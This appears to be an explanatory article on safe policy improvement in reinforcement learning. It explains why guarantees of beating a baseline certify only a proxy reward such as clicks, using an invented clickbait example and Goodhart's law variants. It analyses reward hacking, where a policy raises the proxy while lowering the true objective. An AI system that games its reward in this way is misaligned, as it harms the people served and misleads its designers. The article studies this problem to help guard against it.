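# What a guarantee of improvement over a baseline policy certifies when the reward is only a proxy

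## The setting: a proxy reward, a true objective and a baseline policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which choices to make from the rewards that follow them. Learning by trial and error is often too risky, because a bad choice could harm a patient or drive customers away. Designers can instead use records of how an existing system behaved to search for a better rule for making choices. Safe policy improvement methods return a new rule only if they can guarantee that it very probably scores at least as well as the old one. Otherwise, they keep the old one. The score is whatever number the records hold, such as clicks on a website. That number usually stands in for an outcome that people care about more but can't measure as easily, and a rule can raise the number while making that outcome worse.

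### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s. The agent, the program that makes the choices, takes an action a and receives a single number R(s, a) as its reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. On a news site, the state might be what the site knows about a visitor, the action might be the article at the top of the page, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

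Rewards arrive over time, and a policy's return adds them up, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy (2024) works out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 that comes after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. The return is the average of the discounted sum over everything that chance may do:

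J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ is a convenience that puts the return on the same scale as a single reward. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average of the rewards.

There is another way to write the return, and much of the theory of proxies rests on it. Instead of following the process through time, count how often the policy arrives at each pair of state and action, with the same discount on later visits. This count is the occupancy measure:

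μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Its entries add up to 1. Now take the discounted sum and group its terms by pair instead of by time step. Each pair contributes its reward multiplied by its discounted frequency, so

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) × R(s, a), with the sum running over all pairs of state and action.

The return is therefore the expected reward under the occupancy measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it in this form, and Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same identity without the factor 1 − γ. This form is useful because the occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so one can hold a policy fixed, swap one reward function for another, and see how the return changes.

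The baseline policy π₀ is the existing policy that a new one has to match or beat. In Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, the baseline is also the policy that produced the data. Laidlaw and colleagues call the baseline the "base policy", while Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call it the "reference policy".

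### The true reward and its proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward, R_true, as a function that captures the designer's preferences over outcomes. Whether every goal can be expressed as such a function is debatable, and Murphy remarks that the answer depends on what one means by a goal. The literature on proxies mostly assumes that R_true exists. But nobody can write it down in full or record it at every step, so the agent optimizes a proxy reward, R_proxy, instead.

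Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers pick a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimize than the true objective. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with many human drivers. The true objective is short commutes and the proxy is high average speed. The two are correlated as long as everyone drives normally.

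Pan and colleagues sort mismatches by source. A proxy may include the right considerations but weigh them wrongly, as when a traffic reward penalizes hard acceleration too lightly. It may use a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as speed instead of commute time. It may also measure too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways, which can push congestion onto local streets. Learning the reward from people does not remove the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, designers fit a neural network to people's choices between pairs of outputs and derive a reward from it. That reward is still an approximation, so Karwowski and colleagues recommend treating reward functions in practice as proxies. They connect the danger of optimizing a proxy to Goodhart's law, which holds that a good measure tends to stop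 being good once it becomes a target.

### A news service with three kinds of item

In news recommendation, clicks are a familiar proxy reward. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built a system that learns from clicks which article to show to whom. They reported a 12.5% improvement in clicks over a standard method that ignores context. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic ranking at Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper. Clicks and click rates made up three quarters of the ranking score, and recency made up the rest. The newspaper's stated purpose, however, is to strengthen democracy and freedom of speech. Besides clicks, Holzleitner and colleagues counted "canceled" clicks, where the reader left within five seconds or scrolled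 through less than a tenth of the article.

This example is simplified, and its numbers are invented. A news service shows each visitor one item, which is ordinary, good or bait. The proxy reward is the click rate. The true reward is what the item is worth to the reader on reflection, and the service does not record it.

| Kind of item | Share under the baseline | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
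| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bait | 0.1% | 1.0 | −2.0 |

An ordinary item's value equals its click rate, and a good item's value is slightly below its click rate. Readers always click bait, but it leaves them worse off, and one bait item cancels the value of four ordinary ones. A click rate of one half is plausible. Readers in Aftenposten's control group clicked about 336,000 times on some 641,000 items seen, although that count leaves out articles nobody clicked.

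Each visit is a single step, and what the service shows now has no effect on later visits. Researchers call a one-step problem of this kind a bandit. There is only one state and γ is 0, so the occupancy measure is simply the list of probabilities with which the policy shows each kind of item. The baseline's returns are then weighted averages:

Proxy return: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.099 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.5302

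True return: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.099 × 0.7 + 0.001 × (−2.0) = 0.5173

Compare two very simple alternatives, one that always shows a good item and one that always shows bait.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Proxy minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5302 | 0.5173 | 0.0129 |
| Always good | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Always bait | 1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |

"Always good" beats the baseline on both scores. "Always bait" beats it by a wider margin on the proxy, so anyone who saw only the proxy scores would choose "always bait", even though it is very bad for readers.

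A milder version of this occurred on Twitter. In early 2023 the platform ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the natural baseline is a timeline of the latest posts from the accounts a person follows. Twitter's own randomized experiments had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected both timelines for 806 users and asked them, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked. This shows a gain on the recorded score with no matching gain in what people said they wanted. It is a much weaker case than "always bait", because the result concerns only political tweets and a survey answer is not the true objective either.

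### Estimation error and proxy misspecification

Someone who has only a log of past visits can be wrong about a new policy in two ways, which need different remedies.

Estimation error is the gap between a policy's proxy return as estimated from the log and its actual proxy return. It comes from having too little data. In a log of 1,000 visits under the baseline, good items appear about 99 times, so the estimate of their click rate has a typical error of 0.04. Bait appears once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it does not appear at all. With 100,000 visits, the typical error for good items drops to 0.004, and bait appears about 100 times.

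Proxy misspecification is the gap between a policy's proxy return and its true return. By the occupancy formula,

J(π, R_proxy) − J(π, R_true) = Σ μ_π(s, a) × [R_proxy(s, a) − R_true(s, a)]

This expression contains no estimates, so the gap for "always bait" is 3.0 whether the log holds a thousand visits or a billion. The gap does depend on the policy. The baseline's gap is only 0.0129 because the baseline shows bait once in a thousand visits, even though the proxy is inaccurate about bait. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment in nearly the same way, by averaging the absolute difference between the two rewards over the pairs a policy visits. Both measures give the same figures in the news example because the proxy is never lower than the true reward.

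The word "true" causes confusion here. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy below a chosen performance level is at most δ. They stress that the guarantee concerns the "true (unknown and often unknowable) expected return", by which they mean the actual return rather than the estimated one, still measured by the reward in the data. Laroche and colleagues state explicitly that their notion of safety concerns parametric uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers that describe the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that learning from logs suffers from thin coverage in the data, whereas the fault in their problem lies in the reward function.

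A certificate, in the sense of this literature, is a statement that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π, R_proxy) ≥ J(π₀, R_proxy) − ζ

where ζ is a stated margin. It deals with estimation error. What the designers would like to know is whether J(π, R_true) is at least J(π₀, R_true). Laidlaw and colleagues use this very threshold to define reward hacking: it occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy, because the designers might then have done better to leave the base policy in place. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* has a looser definition, under which a single pair whose proxy reward far exceeds its true reward is enough. By that standard the news service has a reward hacking problem before anyone changes its policy. The comparison with the baseline is the more useful one here, since the certificate makes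 the same comparison under the other reward.

Simple bookkeeping connects the two. Call a policy's proxy return minus its true return its gap. Then

gain in true return = gain in proxy return − growth in the gap

with everything measured from the baseline. For "always good" the proxy gain is 0.2698 and the gap grows by 0.0871, which leaves a true gain of 0.1827. For "always bait" the proxy gain is 0.4698 and the gap grows by 2.9871, so the true return falls by 2.5173. A large gap is not fatal in itself: that of "always good" is nearly eight times the baseline's, and the policy is still an improvement. The trouble starts when the gap grows by more than the proxy return does.

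That can happen even when a policy shows bait only occasionally. Suppose a policy shows bait a fraction p of the time and good items otherwise. Its proxy return is 0.8 + 0.2p, which rises with p. Its true return is 0.7 − 2.7p, which drops below the baseline's once p passes about 6.8%. At 10% bait, the policy scores 0.82 on the proxy and 0.43 on the true reward. The policy would be certified even if there were no estimation error, because the certificate guarantees a minimum gain in proxy return but doesn't limit how much the gap between proxy and true return can grow. The question is what, if anything, can limit that growth.

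## How a guarantee of improvement over a baseline is obtained

Much of the literature on safe policy improvement builds on three constructions. High-confidence policy improvement picks one new policy and tests it statistically. Robust baseline regret searches for a policy that beats the baseline in every model of the environment that fits the data. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, lets the new policy depart from the baseline only where the logged data contain enough examples. All three can certify a policy before anyone runs it, and all three take the reward from the logged data or from a function the designers wrote beforehand.

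### Testing one candidate on data set aside

Suppose a designer compares many policies on one log and certifies the one that looks best. Every comparison has some chance of flattering a bad policy, and the search favours the policies that got lucky. Thomas and colleagues point out that with just two candidates, each tested at an error rate of δ, the chance of certifying a bad one can already reach 2δ. Their remedy is to split the log. One fifth goes to the search, which ends with a single candidate. The remaining four fifths serve for one test of that candidate:

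1. Estimate the candidate's return from the test data.
2. Subtract an allowance for chance, which gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Return the candidate if the bound reaches a threshold chosen by the user. Otherwise report that there is no solution, and keep the baseline.

The first step is to estimate the candidate's return from data the baseline produced. Importance sampling does this by weighting each recorded sequence of choices by how likely it is under the candidate relative to the baseline. The weight is the product over all steps of π(a|s)/π₀(a|s). The estimate is the average, over all sequences, of the discounted sum of rewards multiplied by the weight. It is unbiased as long as the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. Otherwise, if rewards are never negative, the estimate is too low on average.

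In this example, a candidate policy for the news service shows ordinary items half the time and good items the other half. The test data contain 1,000 visits, and items and clicks turn up about as often as expected.

| Kind of item | Visits | Clicks | Weight | Clicks × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 | 250 |
| Good | 99 | 79 | 0.5 / 0.099 = 5.05 | 399 |
| Bait | 1 | 1 | 0 / 0.001 = 0 | 0 |

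The weighted clicks add up to 649, so the estimate is 0.649 clicks per visit. The candidate's actual proxy return is 0.65. The baseline got 530 clicks on the same visits, so 0.53 is a natural threshold.

The allowance for chance is harder, because some weights can be very large. The policy from the previous section, which shows bait 10% of the time and good items otherwise, has a weight on bait of 0.1/0.001 = 100. With the same 1,000 visits, its estimated return is 0.82, and a single click on bait contributes 0.1 of that.

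The problem gets much worse over many steps because the weights multiply. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Over 20 steps, the largest possible weighted return was about 10 to the power 9.4, but the largest in 100,000 recorded runs was 316, and the average was 0.191. A textbook inequality that depends on the largest possible value gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million for a return that has to lie between 0 and 1.

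Their solution is to cut every weighted return off at a cap c before averaging. Lowering the largest values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the return. With n independent records and a single cap, the bound is

average − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2v ln(2/δ) / (n − 1) )

where the average and the variance v are those of the capped values. On the mountain car data this gave 0.154. The cap has to be fixed without looking at the records that go into the bound, so the method sets aside a twentieth of the data to choose it.

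Thomas and colleagues also offer two ways to get a bound from less data. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, and the bootstrap resamples the data many times to see how much the average varies. Both rest on an assumption that is not strictly true, so Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe". In their experiments, the algorithms wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although they were set to allow 5%.

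Here is how the two news candidates fare at δ = 0.05, with the cap set at each candidate's weight on good items:

| Candidate | t-test, 1,000 visits | Capped bound, 1,000 visits | Capped bound, 10,000 visits | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half ordinary, half good | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 90% good, 10% bait | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

With 1,000 visits, both candidates pass the t-test but fail the stricter test, which they pass with 10,000. The second candidate gets the higher bound from the 10,000 visits, although its true return is well below the baseline's 0.517. The statistics are still correct, because the theorem is about the expected sum of recorded rewards, which here are clicks.

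The user supplies the threshold as a number, which in the experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's return. If the estimate is too low, a policy can pass the test and still be worse than the baseline, and δ does not account for this. The guarantee also assumes that future visitors behave like past ones. Thomas and colleagues say that their guarantees are only approximate where the model of the environment is not exact.

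### The advertising application

Online advertising was an early application of these bounds. Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator of visitors to a Fortune 50 company's website, using data from the site. The simulator represented each visitor with 31 numbers, and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement at each of 20 steps. The reward was 1 if the simulated visitor clicked and 0 otherwise.

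The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per sequence of 20 steps, or one click for every 260 advertisements. A new policy averaged about 0.086. With two million recorded sequences, the 95% confidence lower bound on the new policy's average was 0.077, barely above the existing policy's. Another three million sequences raised the bound to 0.0803. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day could realistically collect this much data. The paper on high-confidence policy improvement used almost the same set-up with data from a different company.

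So the certified quantity was clicks in a simulator, not sales or the satisfaction of visitors.

Clicks can be counted per visit or per visitor, and a policy can score higher on one measure and lower on the other because it can affect how often people return. In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh applied the same bounds to logs from two banks' websites. The smaller log held about 200,000 interactions, each showing one of seven offers. They trained one policy to maximize clicks per visit and another to maximize clicks per visitor, which they call life-time value. In their example, one policy gets a click on half of all visits but nobody returns, so it earns 0.5 clicks per visitor. The other gets 6 clicks from 17 visits by 4 people, which is a lower rate per visit but 1.5 clicks per visitor.

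In the bank data, each of the two policies scored higher than the other on the measure it was trained for. A bank that certified the first policy on clicks per visit would have had a valid certificate but fewer clicks per visitor than with the second policy. The bank could check this because both measures come from the same log, but it could not check an outcome that the log leaves out.

### Constraints that the user writes

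High-confidence policy improvement has one built-in requirement, that the return reach a threshold. In 2019 Philip Thomas and several co-authors generalized it in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a paper in the journal *Science*. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes one or more functions g that are positive when the result is unacceptable, and for each one chooses an error rate δ. The algorithm then looks for a solution that scores well on its main objective, subject to

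P( g(solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every g. The probability is over the random data that the algorithm receives. The usual procedure is familiar: search on one part of the data, test every constraint on the rest, and report that there is no solution if the test fails. High-confidence policy improvement fits this scheme if g is the threshold minus the policy's return.

The framework also allows constraints that do not concern the reward. In one of the 2019 examples, which involves insulin dosing, the user can require that a new dosing rule not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. Later researchers have extended the framework to SPIBB and to language models.

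For the news service, an editor could require that the share of readers who leave an article within five seconds not go up. This constraint would block clickbait that drives readers away that quickly, but not clickbait that they finish and later regret. A Seldonian guarantee covers only what the user wrote, so its value depends on how well the user can name the harm and find data on it. It still improves on a guarantee about clicks alone, because people can often name a particular harm even when they can't write down everything they value.

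### The worst-case difference from the baseline

Another approach builds the caution into the search for a policy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, first estimate from the log how likely each action in a given state is to lead to each next state. They give each state-action pair an error bound e(s, a), which shrinks as the log holds more examples of the pair. The bounds are large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true transition probabilities all lie within them. The uncertainty set consists of all models within these bounds.

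Write J(π, M) for the return of π in model M. The method looks for the policy that solves

maximize over π: the minimum over M in the uncertainty set of [ J(π, M) − J(π₀, M) ]

The baseline scores exactly 0 here, since it never differs from itself. The best policy therefore scores at least 0, and if the actual environment is in the set, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

An older and simpler test accepts the new policy only if its return in its worst model is at least as high as the baseline's return in its best model. This is too strict because both policies will run in the same environment. When the errors are large, even the baseline can fail the test against itself. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the data are precise and the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline. Both policies then reach a second state, where they do the same thing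 and the outcome is worth either +10 or −10. The older test rejects the new policy because its worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10. But the new policy is better by 1 either way, since the returns are 11 and 10 if the outcome is good and −9 and −10 if it is bad.

The best policy may also have to choose at random. In another of their examples, one action beats the baseline by 1 under the first plausible model and ties with it under the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees a gain of 0.5 on average.

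Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem this approach poses is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard, because a single model has to make the new policy do badly and the baseline do well, and these aims can conflict in states that both policies visit. The proof shows that a fast algorithm for this problem could also be used to quickly solve Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

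The problem becomes easy if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, leaving only the new policy's worst case to compute. The paper's practical algorithm assumes this, on the grounds that the baseline usually generated the data. In a small simulation of customers using a website, the algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, when a policy optimized for the estimated model alone could be much worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that the assumption removes the algorithm's caution when the baseline takes every action some of the time, since the algorithm then treats the effects of all actions as exactly known.

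The only uncertainty in this construction is about which state follows an action. Petrik and colleagues assume the true reward is known and say that extending the method to estimated rewards is straightforward. The true reward here is just the function r in their model, and the theorem compares returns under r.

### Copying the baseline where the data are thin

SPIBB uses a simple rule instead of searching for the best worst-case policy. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability in each state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those sampled at least N times there.

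Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with a state in which the baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first and last actions are rare in the log, so SPIBB leaves them at 0.1 and 0.2 and gives the other 0.7 to the third action. It doesn't favor the fourth action, which has the highest estimate, because that estimate rests on too little data. A variant of the algorithm that can lower the probability of rare actions but never raise it would drop the first action and give the third 0.8.

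For the news service, take a log of 10,000 visits and a threshold of 20. Bait appears about 10 times, below the threshold, so its share stays at 0.1%. Ordinary items lose their whole share to good items, which get more clicks. The proxy return rises to 0.800 and the true return to 0.697. Readers benefit because bait is rare in the log; the rule uses no other information that could identify bait as harmful. With 100,000 visits, bait appears about 100 times and passes the threshold. The rule then allows the policy to show any amount of bait, which has the highest click rate.

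SPIBB's theorem gives a certificate with the margin

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) ) − estimated gain

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest absolute value a return can have. Returns in this literature are discounted sums without the factor 1 − γ. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy does than the baseline in the model estimated from the log.

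The proof treats the copied choices as part of the environment, which leaves a smaller decision problem where every available choice has enough examples. In that problem, the estimated and actual returns of any permitted policy differ by at most 2εV/(1 − γ), where ε is the square root in the formula. The new policy and the baseline are both permitted, so the estimated difference between their returns can be off by up to twice that amount.

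How large must the counts be? For the simpler case where every pair is well sampled and nothing has to be copied, Laroche and colleagues derive from a theorem of Petrik and colleagues that the policy with the highest estimated return is safe if every count is at least

8V² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) × ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ)

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. Their product is about 8.2 million visits to each state-action pair, or at least 820 million across the 100 pairs. The guarantee in SPIBB's own theorem includes the estimated gain only if each pair that SPIBB does not copy from the baseline has four times as many visits, about 32.8 million.

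In the SPIBB experiments, the threshold was a setting to tune, with values such as 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With a threshold of 20 and the other inputs as above, the first term of ζ is about 128. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 128, less the estimated gain, on a scale where no return exceeds 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at the settings people use, and the case for SPIBB at those settings has to rest on experiments.

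The experiments are fairly convincing. The main one uses a five-by-five grid, with the same 25 states and 4 actions as the calculation. The agent starts in one corner and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline has a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, so the margin of 0.1 in the calculation is half of the possible improvement. Logs of between 10 and 10,000 runs were generated, each algorithm was trained on each log, and the procedure was repeated 100,000 times. The reported results are the overall average and the average of the worst 1%, which matters more for safety.

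Ordinary learning from the log beat the baseline on average but regularly produced terrible policies, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the log only once or twice, and the algorithm overvalued those that happened to turn out well. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1%, with a slight exception for low thresholds and logs of only 10 runs. The variant allowed to reduce rare actions did better still, although no theorem covers it. An algorithm that maximized its worst-case return learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never headed for the goal. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe, but it had been tuned to a confidence of only 10%, so the experiment did not test it at the usual 95%.

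SPIBB also performed well on randomly generated problems. When the baseline was very good, only the SPIBB algorithms stayed safe in the worst 1% of results. A version with a neural network improved on the baseline in a simulated helicopter task.

SPIBB has to know the baseline's probabilities to copy them, though later work estimates them from the log. It handles long sequences better than methods based on importance sampling do. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data those methods need grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For a fixed V, SPIBB's margin grows only in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

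### A failed proof and tighter bounds

Soft-SPIBB, a 2019 follow-up, replaced the hard threshold with a budget. The new policy may change any action, but changes to poorly sampled actions use up more of the budget. The method was presented as provably safe, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof is invalid.

The proof limits how fast uncertainty can grow by assuming that the expected error at the next state-action pair is at most κ times the error at the current one, for some κ below 1/γ. Scholl and colleagues describe a simple environment that violates this assumption, in which one state leads to n final states with equal probability. Each final state gets about 1/n of the visits, and errors shrink with the square root of the count, so the error at the next step is at least √n times larger. With γ = 0.95,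 two final states are enough, since √2 is about 1.41 and 1/γ is about 1.05. The flaw does not affect the original SPIBB theorem. Scholl and colleagues changed the algorithm and proved the new version safe. When they tested all the provably safe algorithms, the bounds became useful only with huge amounts of data.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen et al., 2023) reduces the amount of data that SPIBB's theorem requires. The formula contains the term 2^|S| because an action might lead to any of the |S| states. The paper's proof replaces each such outcome with a chain of yes-or-no questions, asking first whether the first state followed, then, if not, whether the second did, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so the exponential term disappears and the logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The algorithm stays the same because the chain exists only in the proof. For the inputs above, the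 requirement falls from 32.8 million to about 18.3 million visits per pair. The saving grows with the number of states, because the old requirement grows roughly in proportion to that number and the new one only with its logarithm.

A second version of their bound is tighter still. On the gridworld, it began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. They still consider the required counts infeasible in practice, because with 100 states and 90% confidence, both versions need more than 10 million visits per state-action pair. More recently, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to reduce the data needed, and *Deep SPI* (2025) works with world models, which are learned simulators of the environment.

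### The reward inside the uncertainty set

Some of these constructions do allow for uncertainty about the reward, and one might hope that this covers the difference between proxy and true reward. Laroche and colleagues define their uncertainty set with two conditions. The transition probabilities must lie within e(s, a) of their estimates, and the reward must satisfy

|R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| ≤ e(s, a) × R_max

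where R̂(s, a) is the average of the rewards logged for that pair and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The error e(s, a) is the same as before and shrinks with the square root of the count. The only doubt about the reward in this set is therefore whether the logged average has settled down. As the log grows, the set closes in on the expected value of whatever the log records. Wienhöft and colleagues leave out even this much, since they treat the reward function as given.

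In the news service, the set soon excludes the true reward of bait. Bait has a logged average of 1.0 and a true reward of −2.0, a difference of 3. Let R_max be 2, so that a reward of −2 is possible, and let δ be 0.05. With one state and three actions, e is √(2 ln(240)/n) after n visits to bait. After four visits, e × R_max is 3.3, so the set still contains the true reward. After five visits, e × R_max is 2.96, which is less than 3, so the guarantee no longer considers the true reward.

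## Which forms of Goodhart's law the guarantee covers

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, after central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that used to track it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that in most cases the measure stopped tracking inflation once it became a target. The law has since become a label for several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

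- Regressional: options with a high proxy value tend to have a high true value, but they also tend to have errors in their favour, so choosing by the proxy selects for both.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone acts on a correlation between proxy and goal, and the action changes the proxy without changing the goal in the same way.
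- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the relationship.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that the four forms tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A designer who has dealt with one should therefore not assume the others are under control.

Most of the four forms can appear both as estimation error and as proxy misspecification, and the certificate helps only with estimation error.

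### Selection on estimation error

Suppose the news service tests 100 new policies, each on a separate set of 1,000 visits, and every policy has the same true click rate as the baseline, 0.53. Each measured click rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of about 0.016. The highest of 100 such measurements is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The best-looking policy therefore appears to get about 0.57 clicks per visit, although it is no better than the baseline.

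Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. For options of equal value with independent, normally distributed errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives 2.5 for 100 options.

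Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not need equal values or normal errors. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest actual value the best. Then

winner's estimate − winner's value ≥ winner's estimate − best's value ≥ best's estimate − best's value

The first step holds because the best option's value is at least the winner's, and the second holds because the winner's estimate is at least the best option's. The last expression is the estimation error for one fixed option, which averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

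The curse is worst when the options are equally good. With three options whose values lie one standard error apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and with a spacing of three standard errors it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaces the 0.22 and 0.00 that a faulty simulation produced in the original article. A search through slight variants of one policy comes close to the worst case. But estimates from a shared log tend to err in the same direction, which makes the curse milder. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, choosing between them adds no further bias.

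The held-out test from the previous section removes the problem. On fresh visits, the winner's expected click rate is 0.53 again, and its chance of passing a test with a 5% error rate is 5%. Testing all 100 policies at that rate on the data used to compare them would give a 99.4% chance of certifying at least one. The winner's curse is most severe when the options are similar. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a selected option's value and finds that cross-fitting, which rotates the parts of the data used for choosing and for evaluating, works best in that case.

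Fresh data corrects the estimate but doesn't improve the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with Smith and Winkler's article, stresses that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad; the error is in the value the optimizer expects from them. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which moves each estimate towards the analyst's prior belief and adjusts noisier estimates more. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst needs a source for those prior probabilities. A held-out test doesn't need them, which is a good reason to base a certificate on it.

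### Noise built into the proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional Goodhart as a proxy that equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. In the last example the noise came from a small sample, but it can also be a lasting property of the proxy. For instance, some page layouts attract accidental taps, and a policy that favours them will get extra clicks every time anyone measures it.

Suppose that, across the candidate policies, true gains over the baseline follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy gain is the true gain plus independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state the general formula, which in this case reduces to

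expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true gains / (variance of true gains + variance of noise)

When the variances are equal, the factor is one half, so a policy with a proxy gain of 2 has an expected true gain of 1. The two components of the proxy gain have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of it.

Estimation error adds a third variance to the denominator. If the estimated proxy gain is 2 and the estimation error also has variance 1, the expected true gain is 2/3. A log ten times as long cuts that variance to 0.1 and raises the expected true gain to 0.95. An infinite log raises it only to 1. Even then, the true gain of any particular policy varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the policy is worse than the baseline. A certificate with δ = 0.05 would therefore be correct about clicks but would not be a 95%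 guarantee about value.

This is still the mildest of the failures. The expected true gain has the same sign as the proxy gain and rises with it, so choosing the highest proxy score remains the best choice available. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that the original law was about this effect. That seems fair, since the promised gain is too large here but the relationship between proxy and goal does not collapse.

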